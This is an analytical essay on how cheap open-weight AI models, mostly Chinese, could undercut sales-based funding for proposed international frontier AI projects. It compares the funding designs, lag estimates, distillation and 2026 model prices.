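# Cheap open-weight AI and the funding of an international frontier AI project

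## The question and the terms it needs

In AI policy, a joint project is an organisation through which several governments together fund and oversee the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time. Many proposals are named after older collaborations, such as a "CERN for AI" (the European particle physics laboratory), an "Airbus for AGI" (the aircraft maker) or an "Intelsat for AGI" (which set up the first global satellite communications network). Several would have the project cover part of its costs by selling access to its models.

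Developers outside any such project, most of them Chinese, already publish models that trail the best by some months and cost far less to use. If a ministry or an insurance company can get a nearly equivalent model elsewhere for much less, the project may lose its customers, and then perhaps its government backers. It would then have to either race further ahead to have something worth selling or settle for a narrower role. Whether any of this would happen depends first on the somewhat unusual economics of AI models.

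### What it costs to make a model and to run one

A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine what output it produces for a given input. During training, a large cluster of specialised chips sets these numbers by working through an enormous body of text and then graded practice tasks, adjusting the numbers slightly at each step to improve the output. This can take months. The developer also pays for researchers, data and many failed experiments. It spends all this money before the model has any customers. Economists call this a fixed cost because the amount doesn't depend on how many people use the model.

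The European Union's plan for seven AI "gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each, gives some idea of the scale. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the EU is offering firms €10 billion towards them and hopes to attract another €20 billion of private money, a total of a little over €4 billion a site. Each site can serve many purposes over several years, so this is not the cost of one model. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note with a draft treaty attached, forecasts that the largest single training runs will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. That figure extrapolates a trend, in a note that its author calls work in progress, and it could be off by a lot. Even a tenth of it would be more than most governments could fund alone.

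Running the finished model to produce answers is called inference. A short answer uses a little chip time and electricity, usually worth less than a cent, while a long job, such as working through a software project for hours, can cost many dollars. These costs rise only when somebody uses the model, and users normally pay.

Sellers charge in two main ways. Individuals and office workers mostly buy subscriptions, with a flat monthly fee and some cap on use. Companies that build AI into their own software mostly pay by the token, the unit of text (about three-quarters of an English word) in which the industry measures AI use. Their software sends requests through an API, a connection that lets one program use another, and the seller bills them per million tokens.

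An example with invented numbers shows why price matters so much to a business with high upfront costs and low running costs. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to train and $2 per million tokens to run, and the developer charges $10 per million. Each million tokens sold leaves $8 towards the training cost, so the developer breaks even after selling 1.25 billion of these million-token units. If a rival forces the price down to $4, each unit leaves only $2, and the developer has to sell 5 billion units to break even, four times as many. At a price of $2, it recovers none of the training cost, however much it sells.

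### When a developer publishes the weights

The developer of a closed model keeps the model's weights, which are its trained parameters, on its own servers or those of a few partners, and sells access to the model. Anyone may download and run an open-weight model under the terms of its licence, though some licences restrict large commercial users. Even when the download is free, running a large model takes expensive hardware. Still, releasing the weights changes the developer's position as a seller considerably.

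Any company with suitable chips can now offer the model. Hosting companies with the same weights sell the same product, so they compete on price, speed and reliability, and the price tends to fall towards the cost of inference plus a thin margin. The hosts don't have to recover the cost of training, because they didn't pay it. A customer that doesn't trust them can run the model on its own machines and keep its data in-house. The developer can stop releasing new models, but it can't withdraw copies of the old one, and hosts can keep offering them at whatever price they can manage.

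How much cheaper open-weight models are depends on the task and on who makes the estimate. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, says the cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for many routine jobs. That figure is an upper limit, and Mozilla has long advocated open software, so the typical saving may be smaller. Even a fivefold difference, though, would be large enough for a finance department to question paying for the more expensive models.

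### Commoditization, lag, quality gap and outside option

*Commoditization* occurs when rival products become so alike that buyers choose on price. If a law firm finds that four models summarise its contracts equally well and picks the cheapest, contract summaries have become a commodity, even if the models differ widely in their ability at mathematics.

The *lag* is the time between a capability appearing at the frontier and appearing in an open-weight model. If a frontier model first passes a difficult exam in January and an open-weight model first passes it in July, the lag on that exam is six months.

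The *quality gap* is the difference in capability between the frontier model and the best open-weight model at one moment. If the frontier model completes 80 of 100 test tasks and the open-weight model completes 65, the gap on that test is 15 tasks. People often treat the quality gap and the lag as the same thing, but the gap can change while the lag stays the same. If the lag holds steady at six months while progress at the frontier speeds up, the gap widens. When a test is nearly solved, the gap on it shrinks to almost nothing, although the lag may not have changed. Buyers mostly notice the quality gap, while governments that worry about losing a strategic lead tend to ask about the lag. A model is *near-frontier* when it is close enough to the frontier that many buyers would accept it in place of the best one, so the same model can be near-frontier for a call centre and far from it for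 a drug company.

An *outside option* is what a customer gets if it does not buy from the joint project, or what a government gets if it does not pay into it. For a hospital that needs help with discharge letters, the outside option might be an open-weight model on its own server. The better that option is, the less the project can charge the hospital and the fewer conditions it can impose.

### Why people want a joint project

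Forethought makes the fullest case for an international AGI project, which it defines as one that the governments of multiple countries sponsor and meaningfully oversee. It defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. Its main worry is racing, in which developers who fear losing to a rival skimp on safety to stay ahead. A single project with no serious competitor could slow down, or stop for a few months, when the systems become dangerous. It could also pool safety work and guard its model weights better than private firms do. Compared with a project run by the United States alone, an international one would make it harder for any one country to end up in control of the technology.

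The same note lists the drawbacks. A project run by many governments is likely to be bureaucratic, which could make it incompetent or cause it to fall behind. With more participants, secrets can leak from more places. Compared with well-regulated private firms, one central project puts more power in fewer hands and may innovate less. Forethought still tentatively favours an international project.

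Much of this case depends on the project having a monopoly, or at least a long lead. Near-frontier models outside the project weaken that case, apart from any effect on funding. If outside developers are six months behind and keep working at the same pace, the project can pause for about six months before they catch up. Forethought therefore proposes that members, and any outside country that wants the benefits on offer, agree not to train models using more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations without the project's permission. A country that refused would lose AI-related trade but could continue training.

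Supporters want different things from a joint project. Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, argues for merging existing frontier efforts into one secure, safe and transparent project, which is close to Forethought's aim. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a proposal from Oxford, focuses more on sovereignty. It urges "bridge powers" to develop advanced AI together before they become more dependent on others and a two-sided world order becomes entrenched. A government that wants sovereignty may view an open-weight model quite differently from one that fears a race, because a model it can run at home and nobody else can switch off already gives it part of the independence it wants.

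The label "CERN for AI" covers several different kinds of project. One commenter on *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, in a reply openly drafted with an AI model, cites a Simon Institute count of 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that use the label. They include publicly funded counterweights to commercial laboratories, institutes that test other people's models, shared European computing, and joint efforts to build frontier models. The argument about lost sales applies fully only to a project that builds frontier models and sells access to them.

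### Whether one exists

As of December 2026 no joint project is running, but seven European governments have just announced something close to one. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) reports that Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative with the European Commission on 2 December. The initiative pools public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory, with the stated aim of reducing reliance on American and Chinese providers. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that the laboratory is to be non-profit, with €800 million in private commitments over five years on top of the public computing time. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over €1 billion, presumably because it includes the computing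 time, and says operations are expected to start in the second quarter of 2027.

This case is limited evidence. The private commitments come to €160 million a year, and the whole initial sum is roughly a thousandth of what Forethought expects one leading training run to cost by 2030. That can pay for good research and perhaps a respectable model, but not for a place at the frontier by the usual route of outspending everyone else on computing. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative* described a French, German and Commission plan with a very similar name and a launch date in the first quarter of 2026. If the current initiative is that plan's successor, the timetable has also slipped.

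Other cooperation between governments does not include building a model. The gigafactories will provide computing capacity, and firms will bid to build them. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). In October Britain and Canada renewed an agreement to share information on AI risks and explore coordinated evaluations (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). So governments can already pool some safety work without a joint project or selling anything.

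### The argument in five claims

The worry about cheap models and a joint project is a chain of five claims.

1. The project needs sales. Its revenue base, meaning the set of payers and payments on which its budget rests, includes customers as well as member governments, and the project cannot stay at the frontier without the customers.
2. Cheap models stay close. Open-weight developers keep the lag and the quality gap small, even as frontier training becomes more expensive.
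3. Buyers therefore leave or pay less.
4. Governments then lose interest, because the project no longer earns what its founders promised or no longer offers much that they cannot get elsewhere.
5. The project must race or shrink. It either spends heavily to open up a gap that customers will pay for, or gives up on the frontier and does something smaller.

Each of these can be false independently of the other. The first is false of a project that taxpayers fund in full, as they do a good deal of defence research. It is somewhat plausible for the more commercial designs. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) favours Intelsat over CERN as a model, partly on the expectation that the main uses of AGI will be commercial. The second could be false if a training ban held, chips became scarce outside the project, or frontier developers managed to prevent distillation, the training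 of a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

The third claim could be false even if the second is true. Many companies already practise routing, sending each task to the cheapest model that can do it. A customer that does this can move most of its work to a cheap model and still pay well for the hardest part. The project would keep that customer, but the revenue from the hardest work may or may not cover a fixed cost of many billions. The fourth claim is more about politics than economics. Governments that joined to restrain one another, or to have a say over a dangerous technology, might not care much if sales fell. The fifth leaves out the possibility that the members pay more and carry on as before.

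Even without any lost sales, cheap models could directly discourage governments from funding the project if finance ministers decide that a free open-weight model is good enough. A tax-funded project would still face this risk, although the first and third claims would not apply to it.

The argument has five steps, so it is much less likely to hold than any one of them. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument about 33%. That figure covers only this route to a race. A joint project could also race because a rival state was catching up, even if the project had all the orders it could fill.

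## How the proposed joint projects would be paid for

A joint project could get money from four sources. Legislatures can make *appropriations*, voting it funds or lending it public computers, paid for by taxes and borrowing. The project can sell *equity*, shares that entitle the holder to part of any future profit. Member governments can buy its services for their own hospitals, tax offices and armies, which is *procurement*. The project can also sell its services on the open market. A cheap rival reduces open-market sales immediately. It affects equity as soon as investors lower their forecasts, procurement when an auditor compares prices, and appropriations only when politicians change their minds.

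The published proposals mix these sources very differently, so some depend on sales much more than others. Of the four most detailed designs, only one includes a total budget and none includes a sales forecast, so readers have to infer each design's dependence on sales from the terms it offers.

### An American-led project that sells shares

Forethought's draft treaty would set up an organisation called Intelsat for AGI. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and four countries that matter to chip production: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Countries in good standing, meaning those that respect the treaty's limit on training and don't attack members, would get 10%, half of it split equally and half split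 by population. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other governments, companies and individuals.

Founders pay in proportion to their shares and may pay partly in kind. Investors receive profits in proportion to what they put in. Countries vote according to their shareholdings, but companies and individuals get no vote.

Forethought expects a trillion-dollar training run by the end of the decade. Countries in good standing apparently receive their 10% of the shares free, so the other 90% would have to cover the cost. If every paid share cost the same, the United States would owe about $578 billion for that run, the other eight founders $167 billion (some $21 billion each on average) and the later buyers $256 billion. The plan is also to make the project's runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. Forethought accepts that governments might struggle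 to put $1 trillion into a single project, let alone $10 trillion. It would therefore start the project fairly soon, while governments can still afford to spend ten times the going rate on a run.

How long that remains true depends on which forecast is right. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* projects that a leading training run will cost $2.8 billion in 2027 and $6.6 billion in 2028, growing 2.4-fold a year. Two more years at that rate would bring it to about $38 billion in 2030, roughly a twenty-sixth of Forethought's $1 trillion. The two figures may not measure the same thing. The notes to the *Blueprint* cite a forecast of trillion-dollar computing *clusters* by 2030, and one cluster serves many runs, while the *Blueprint*'s own projection leaves out researchers' pay. According to the same notes, the underlying method is also unreliable. The difference matters because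 a coalition of rich countries could pay for a $38 billion run from taxes alone, without customers, but almost certainly could not raise $1 trillion that way.

The draft treaty has much less detail on where profits would come from, and it gives no prices or estimate of demand. It promises countries in good standing cheap but restricted API access and the right to trade in AI products. It also lets the project pass its commercial rights to a private company if the move wins two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founders.

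The cheap access would help persuade other countries to accept the limit on training. A government that can already download a good model has less reason to accept that limit in return for a discount on a restricted one. The promises on trade and sovereignty might well count for more, but downloadable near-frontier models would make the cheap access less persuasive even before the project lost any sales.

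### Why staged shares depend on sales before there are any

Selling shares in stages lets the project finance each training run as it comes, but the project must repeatedly persuade new investors that it will make money. How much they will pay for shares depends on the profit they expect from models that do not exist yet, and that profit depends on how much the project can charge for those models.

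Suppose investors expect the project eventually to earn $50 billion a year and value it at 20 times that, or $1 trillion. Selling a 5% stake then raises $50 billion for the next run. Now suppose that, before the project has any customers, a developer elsewhere publishes an open-weight model that is nearly as good, and investors cut their forecast to $20 billion a year. The project is now worth $400 billion, and a 5% stake raises only $20 billion. To raise the original $50 billion, the project would have to sell 12.5%, more than half of the stake set aside for later buyers.

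The founders could cover the shortfall themselves. But the treaty fixes their share of the profit, so they would pay for more of the run without getting a larger share, unless two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders agreed to amend the treaty. If nobody covers the shortfall, the next run is smaller, the quality gap probably narrows, and investors at the following stage have another reason to offer less.

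Some buyers, such as governments, might care less about the sales forecast than about the votes that come with shares, although those votes would give them less influence than they appear to. The United States could decide most questions alone with its 52%, and the founders together hold 67%, just enough for the two-thirds majority that major decisions require. Later buyers would have influence mainly when the founders disagreed.

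A better reason to invest is the chance that the project builds AGI and earns enormous profits. An investor who expects this may not worry about a price war over today's office assistants. But this reason also relies on a forecast of sales, further in the future, and assumes that nobody else will offer AGI for much less soon afterwards. Companies would be the most sensitive to this risk because they have no votes to make up for low profits.

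### What the middle powers would pool

The other designs come from countries that expect to be left out. The *Blueprint* calls them "bridge powers", meaning they have serious AI talent and computers but lack the scale to stay at the frontier alone. They would contribute money, computing time, data or staff, and receive licences in proportion to their contributions. The main model is CERN, whose members pay according to an agreed formula.

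*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter piece presenting the same plan, compares training a model to writing a book and inference to printing copies. Countries would share the cost of training, and each would pay for its own inference. This is sensible because a small member would not subsidise a large member's daily use. It also means the shared fund would have to cover training, which is the expensive part, and would receive nothing from use unless members added a licence fee to the running cost.

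The *Blueprint* identifies reliable AI as an unmet market need. It argues that valuable industries want control over their AI tools and confidence in them before using them widely, and that countries with strong data protection and dependable courts could be the trusted supplier. This is plausible for a bank or a hospital, but the *Blueprint* does not survey such buyers or estimate what they would pay. An open-weight model on the bank's own servers already provides much of the control. To charge a premium, the partnership would therefore have to build models that are noticeably more reliable than its competitors', which so far it only intends to do.

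Two other passages in the *Blueprint* suggest that revenue would be modest. The *Blueprint* concedes that open-weight models may be adequate for many commercial uses, and it promises firms in member countries guaranteed, cheap access to the jointly developed models. The project can't charge its most natural customers a low price and also expect them to pay for the next training run. The *Blueprint* argues that fast-following gets more expensive over time and that governments will eventually stop the release of the most capable weights. These changes would strengthen the partnership's market, but they aren't a reason to expect much income in the first few years.

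The *Blueprint* may also count some public money that won't be available. It values European computing commitments at over €20 billion, but the EU now hopes that private firms will provide two-thirds of the money for its gigafactories. Those firms will want paying users for their chips, and may not want to provide the chips to a partnership at cost.

*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) gives sales a much larger role. It proposes merging existing national laboratories and companies into a Public AI Company that would build frontier models and sell access to them through a single API. Governments could take equity stakes, offer public data and computers on favourable terms, and make *advance market commitments*, in which a buyer promises to purchase a product before it exists. The company's long-term success would depend on competing with products such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek,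 and it would close in an orderly way if it failed to grow.

The first step is much smaller: ten people for three months, with about $150,000 of computing time. Tan and colleagues reject starting with a $2 billion frontier model because, they argue, the world already has enough good open models. The company would first build demand for those models and train its own later. This is a cheap way to find out whether anyone wants the service. But the first customers will learn to be satisfied with open models, and the company will later have to persuade them to switch to its own.

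Tan and colleagues acknowledge the pressure on prices but see it as an opening that a public company could fill. Private firms are giving up on *pre-training*, the first and broadest stage of training, because the largest companies are pulling ahead, open models reduce profit margins, and distillation undermines closed models. A public company would make sense if governments want the wider public benefits and will accept a poor return. The commercial case is rather weak, because whatever drove the private firms out would also affect the public company.

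Demand might also be hard to secure. Airbus had few buyers, many of them national airlines that governments could influence. AI has hundreds of millions of users, and Tan and colleagues conclude that governments will have to concentrate on supply (computers, staff and models). They report that Le Chat, the chatbot from the French company Mistral, had less than 4% of its home market in 2025, so being a domestic product evidently isn't enough to attract users. Consumers are probably the hardest group to win, and Mistral has had somewhat more success with businesses.

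Tan and colleagues also raise the option of running each national branch as a public utility. A regulator would let the branch charge enough to recover the cost of its equipment plus a fixed return. If a branch wrote off a $3 billion cluster over three years with an 8% return, its customers would owe $1.24 billion in the first year, not counting electricity and staff. If half of them left for an open-weight model, the rest would each have to pay twice as much. Water companies seldom have this problem because households can't easily get water elsewhere.

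Taylor and Tan, in *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, describe a version in which the laboratory pre-trains open-source base models. This would help other developers and spread the benefits widely. But anyone could then offer the laboratory's main product, so the laboratory would need income from hosting and support or from public funding.

### The one design with a full budget

In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) estimates that a middle-power project capable of reaching the frontier would cost about $500 billion over four years. Of this, $275–300 billion would go on about three million advanced chips and the buildings to house them. Staff would cost $65 billion, partly because the project would have to match American pay in cash instead of offering shares. Buying existing companies would cost $25 billion, and renting computers until the new ones are ready would cost another $25 billion.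 Energy, grid improvements and access to foreign AI agents would add $16 billion. The remaining $80 billion would fund what Leicht calls a package of bribes, including cheaper electricity and payments to host regions, to keep the support of voters and industries.

Leicht warns that the computing figures could be far off and thinks the project is unlikely to happen. But the budget is useful because it treats sales revenue as a later possibility. Treasuries would pay most of the cost for four years and own the laboratory in return, with some shares sold if it succeeded. A member that left early would lose its contribution. Member governments would be the first customers, and they might have to push their private sectors to use the project's models even where American ones were available. Leicht expects subsidies to continue at first even after the project has a frontier model to sell.

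The initial funding that Telecompaper reports for EFAI, the new European laboratory, is about 1/400 of Leicht's budget. Because EFAI is non-profit, the companies that have pledged money to it can't expect dividends. They presumably want research, staff or influence, so a fall in the price of AI should not affect them much.

### How exposed each design is

The table covers the four proposals with enough detail to compare. The ratings are judgements, since the documents don't give shares of revenue.

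| Design | Appropriations | Equity | Procurement by members | Open-market sales | Exposure to cheap rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | High: founders use public money to buy 67% of the shares | High: 23% sold in stages to pay for later runs | Unspecified | High in the long run: investors expect profits | Moderate for the first run, high for later ones |
| Bridge-power partnership (the *Blueprint*) | High: money, computers, data and staff | None proposed | Moderate: licences, at low prices for members | Low to moderate: industries that need reliability | Low through lost sales |
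| Public AI Company (Airbus for AI) | Moderate: public computers and data, perhaps direct funding | Moderate: state stakes | High: advance commitments | High: meant to compete worldwide | High |
| $500 billion middle-power project (The Moonshot) | Very high: treasuries carry most of four years' cost | Low at first: possible partial sale later | High once a model exists | Low at first, high later | Low for about four years, then high |

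Procurement may be a less reliable source of funding than it looks in the table. If a hospital pays the project €5 million for work that an open-weight model would do for €1 million, the extra €4 million is in effect a contribution to the project from the health budget. A government may be happy to accept that for the sake of security or independence, but it will find the extra spending harder to defend if the cheaper model is equally secure and the hospital is short of nurses.

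The Public AI Company therefore needs sales to stay at the frontier, as does Intelsat for AGI after its first training run or so. The *Blueprint*'s partnership and, until its initial money runs out, Leicht's project mostly do not depend on sales, so the risk to their funding is mainly political.

### Whom a ban on outside training would bind

Of the four designs, only Forethought's protects the project by barring others from training models with more than 10²⁷ operations without its permission. Having fewer rivals should raise prices and therefore the value of the project's shares, but this depends on which rivals the ban removes.

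With the United States as a founder, the ban would certainly cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The project would hire one or more such companies to do its training. The others could exceed the limit only with permission and under inspection, to make sure their models could not meaningfully automate AI research. Under the treaty, a company could get approval for, say, a very large medical model, which might then compete with the project for hospital customers. But on the whole the ban would restrain the American frontier laboratories, which have large training costs to recover and so can't sell at the cost of inference for long.

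Chinese developers make most cheap open-weight models. Forethought would encourage China to join, and the limit would apply to these developers if China did so or at least sought good standing. If China stayed out, the treaty would not bind them, though losing AI-related trade could hurt a company that sells subscriptions abroad. The effect on a company that gives its weights away is less clear. The draft has no rule on free downloads, so a host in a member country could run a Chinese model without buying anything from China. Members could outlaw this, but they would then have to police what people run as well as what they train, which is a much bigger job.

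Developers anywhere can also stay under the limit of 10²⁷ operations. Tan and colleagues assume a price of about $1.50 per chip-hour. At that price, and at about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second (typical of Nvidia's H100 chip), a training run that reached the limit would take around 690 million chip-hours and cost roughly $1 billion. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would need a little under ten months. This leaves low-budget developers plenty of room, since the final training runs of Chinese models in 2025 reportedly cost only a few million dollars. Leicht considers those figures misleading because they leave out experiments and much else, but the limit applies to each model and not to a developer's total spending, so a company could run many experiments without any of them coming near it.

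Developers can also train more capable models below a fixed limit every year. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year, a model that takes 3 × 10²⁷ operations today would take 10²⁷ a year from now, and a developer could train it without permission. Distillation might help further, because the treaty limits the operations used to train a model but doesn't specify whether to count those a stronger model used to produce the training material.

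Forethought expects the project to adjust the limit as methods improve. A lower limit would cover more low-cost developers, but it would also cover more companies and universities in the member countries and make good standing less attractive to everyone else. Smaller clusters are also probably harder to detect.

A model trained just below the limit would not necessarily be near the frontier. If the project used hundreds of times more computing on each run, its models might be so much better that customers would pay the higher price with little complaint. The ban would then have worked even with low-cost developers operating freely below the limit. But this requires the extra computing to produce a lead that others can't copy cheaply within a few months.

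## How open-weight developers stay close to the frontier at low cost

So far, open-weight developers have closed each lead within months, on far smaller budgets. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. Yet in June 2026 Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, published GLM-5.2, which was about as good at short hacking tasks as Anthropic's flagship model from February. That comparison comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute.

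### Why it costs less to follow

A frontier developer spends most of its computing on experiments, many of which fail. A follower can avoid many of these failures by reading published papers, hiring people from the leading companies and studying their products. Sometimes it helps just to know that something can be done. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first *reasoning model*, which works through a problem at length before answering, and several rivals had their own within months. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, trained its reasoning model with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. It guesses, with much less confidence, that o1 took ten times as many.

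Copying has limits. Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. Leaders also copy followers, which is easy when the followers publish their weights. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently still have much to work out for themselves.

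A follower also benefits from training later. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year, a developer that trains six months after the leader needs about 42% less. This explains only a small part of a tenfold difference.

Open-weight developers can also improve a model without training a new one from scratch. In Fast Company Middle East, Shayne Longpre, who researches AI policy at MIT, attributes the shrinking gap partly to progress after a model's release, through further training or more computing time per answer. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, reports that the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI built Kimi K3.1 Pro on the same base model as Kimi K3 but greatly increased *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights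 leadership*, reports that Moonshot's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of working through a computer's command line, rose from 13% to 67% in three months.

The biggest saving available only to followers probably comes from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The answers serve as worked examples, so the follower's model doesn't have to find every solution by trial and error. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. Epoch says MiniMax may have obtained around 100 billion tokens this way, whereas about 4 billion were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model into smaller ones.

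Distillation works better when the student model is larger. R1 scored 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science. A model distilled from it with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Based on patchy evidence of this kind, Epoch guesses that distillation reduces the computing a trailing developer needs several-fold, but less than tenfold.

Staying close to the frontier at low cost may also be getting harder. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, a newsletter essay from March 2026, argues that the most valuable ingredients for models that carry out long jobs are the simulated workplaces where they practise. A rival can't collect those from a model's answers, so it would have to build its own and pay for the practice.

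These savings multiply. If distillation cuts the computing needed to a third and six months of better methods cut it by another 42%, a follower can match the leader's level of six months ago with about a fifth of the computing the leader used. Copied methods and hard work might cover most of the rest. This rough calculation shows how a developer with a tenth of the budget can stay months behind instead of years.

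### How far behind they are

The most widely quoted figure for the lag is four months. It comes from Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the frontier model of the time was not clearly better. It repeatedly resampled the test results and recalculated the scores, and treated the open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. AFP was still citing the four-month average in late October, in *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* (Kitson, 2026).

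That rule favors the open-weight models. Epoch estimated in September that frontier scores had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a four-month lag would equal a gap of about 4.7 points. But the average gap over the same five months was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at that pace. When Epoch required the open-weight model to outscore the older closed one, the lag rose to six months, or about 7 points. Since buyers mostly notice the quality gap, the longer figure is more useful to a seller.

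Whether the lag is growing depends on how one measures it. Epoch AI put it at three months and about 7 points in October 2025, so by that measure it has widened slightly. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) finds that open-weight models are catching up faster. It divides recent history into three eras, each with its own tests, and measures how long open-weight models took to match the first leading model of each era. They took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, but only 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and six to match OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues say the time halves with each era, but three eras are weak evidence for that, and six months is well over half of 8.5.

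The two findings are compatible. Followers may now reach any fixed level sooner, but the leaders release new models more often than they used to, so they may have moved further on by then.

Epoch gives two reasons why its figure may understate the true gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Leading companies also keep some of their best models unreleased, so the comparison excludes them.

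The gap is also larger on long tasks. AISI tested models on 70 short hacking tasks, where GLM-5.2 was about four months behind. It also ran simulated attacks on a company network, including one with 32 steps that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of that attack and then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and its set-up probably underrated the open-weight models slightly. Its internal tests in 2025 had found lags of 6 to 10 months, so the open-weight models had narrowed the gap in hacking by the summer.

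Open-weight developers may no longer be as close to the frontier. In April two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has recorded, and no open-weight model in its tests had matched them. An October entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in hacking. A September entry puts the gap at about seven months on an unusual visual reasoning test, which asks models about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

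Kimi K3.1 Pro is the clearest example of how much the gap with closed models can vary by task. In Moonshot's own comparison, it scores 65.7 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4. On a scientific computing version of that test, it scores 38.1, against 63.3 for Opus and 68.1 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to the Korean post, it scores 31.5 on rebuilding whole programs, against 65.0 for the closed competition.

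Users also notice things that scores don't measure. Cloutier and colleagues report that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on their own combined score, but they still prefer Fable for daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it. Overall, the evidence suggests that open-weight models lag by about half a year on popular kinds of work and rather more on long or unfamiliar tasks. These estimates are based on how old a closed model an open-weight one can match, so they don't show how long a joint project's next model would stay ahead.

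### What the 2026 models cost

Several strong open-weight models came out in 2026, including DeepSeek V4 in April and GLM-5.2 in June. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight model at 2.8 trillion parameters, and the American start-up Thinking Machines made its debut with Inkling, designed for customers to adapt. Meta released Muse Spark Open in October and says it is small enough to run on two high-end Apple desktop computers (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). France's Mistral released Large 4 around the same time. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

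The table gives list prices on 25 November 2026 from Solvimon's *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026). Solvimon sells billing software, so it has an interest in making AI prices look complicated, but the prices are public. The last column shows the monthly bill for a business that sends 30 million tokens and receives 30 million.

| Model | Open weights? | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Monthly bill |
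|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra | No | $8.00 | $40.00 | $1,440 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | $4.00 | $20.00 | $720 |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | $3.00 | $15.00 | $540 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes | $2.00 | $10.00 | $360 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol | No | $2.00 | $10.00 | $360 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Yes | $0.70 | $2.10 | $84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (off-peak) | Yes | $0.66 | $1.98 | $79 |

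Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model in the table, costs a quarter as much as the most expensive closed models but the same as the mid-range ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepSeek and Mistral are much cheaper, at roughly a seventeenth or eighteenth of the top price. Meta lets hosting companies set the price of Muse Spark Open. An earlier closed version, Muse Spark 1.1, cost $1.25 for input and $4.25 for output, according to handyai in *Model Drop*.

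Prices per token can mislead because some models use many more tokens than others. Solvimon cites a finding that Kimi K3 used so many at launch that comparable jobs cost 50 to 70% more than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, despite similar list prices. AISI found that, on hacking tasks both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The second saving is 45-fold, close to the upper limit that Mozilla's Krikorian gave for routine work.

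### Why several hosts push the price down

Competition between hosts pushes the price towards the cost of inference, and Kimi K3 illustrates how low that cost might be. Its weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so a host might spread them over 32 Nvidia H100 chips, which together have enough memory for the weights and users' requests. At $1.50 per chip-hour, the price that Tan and colleagues assume, the chips cost $48 an hour. If they can produce 10,000 tokens a second across all users, an invented but plausible figure, they produce 36 million tokens an hour at $1.33 per million. If the host can fill only a quarter of that capacity, the cost rises to $5.33 per million.

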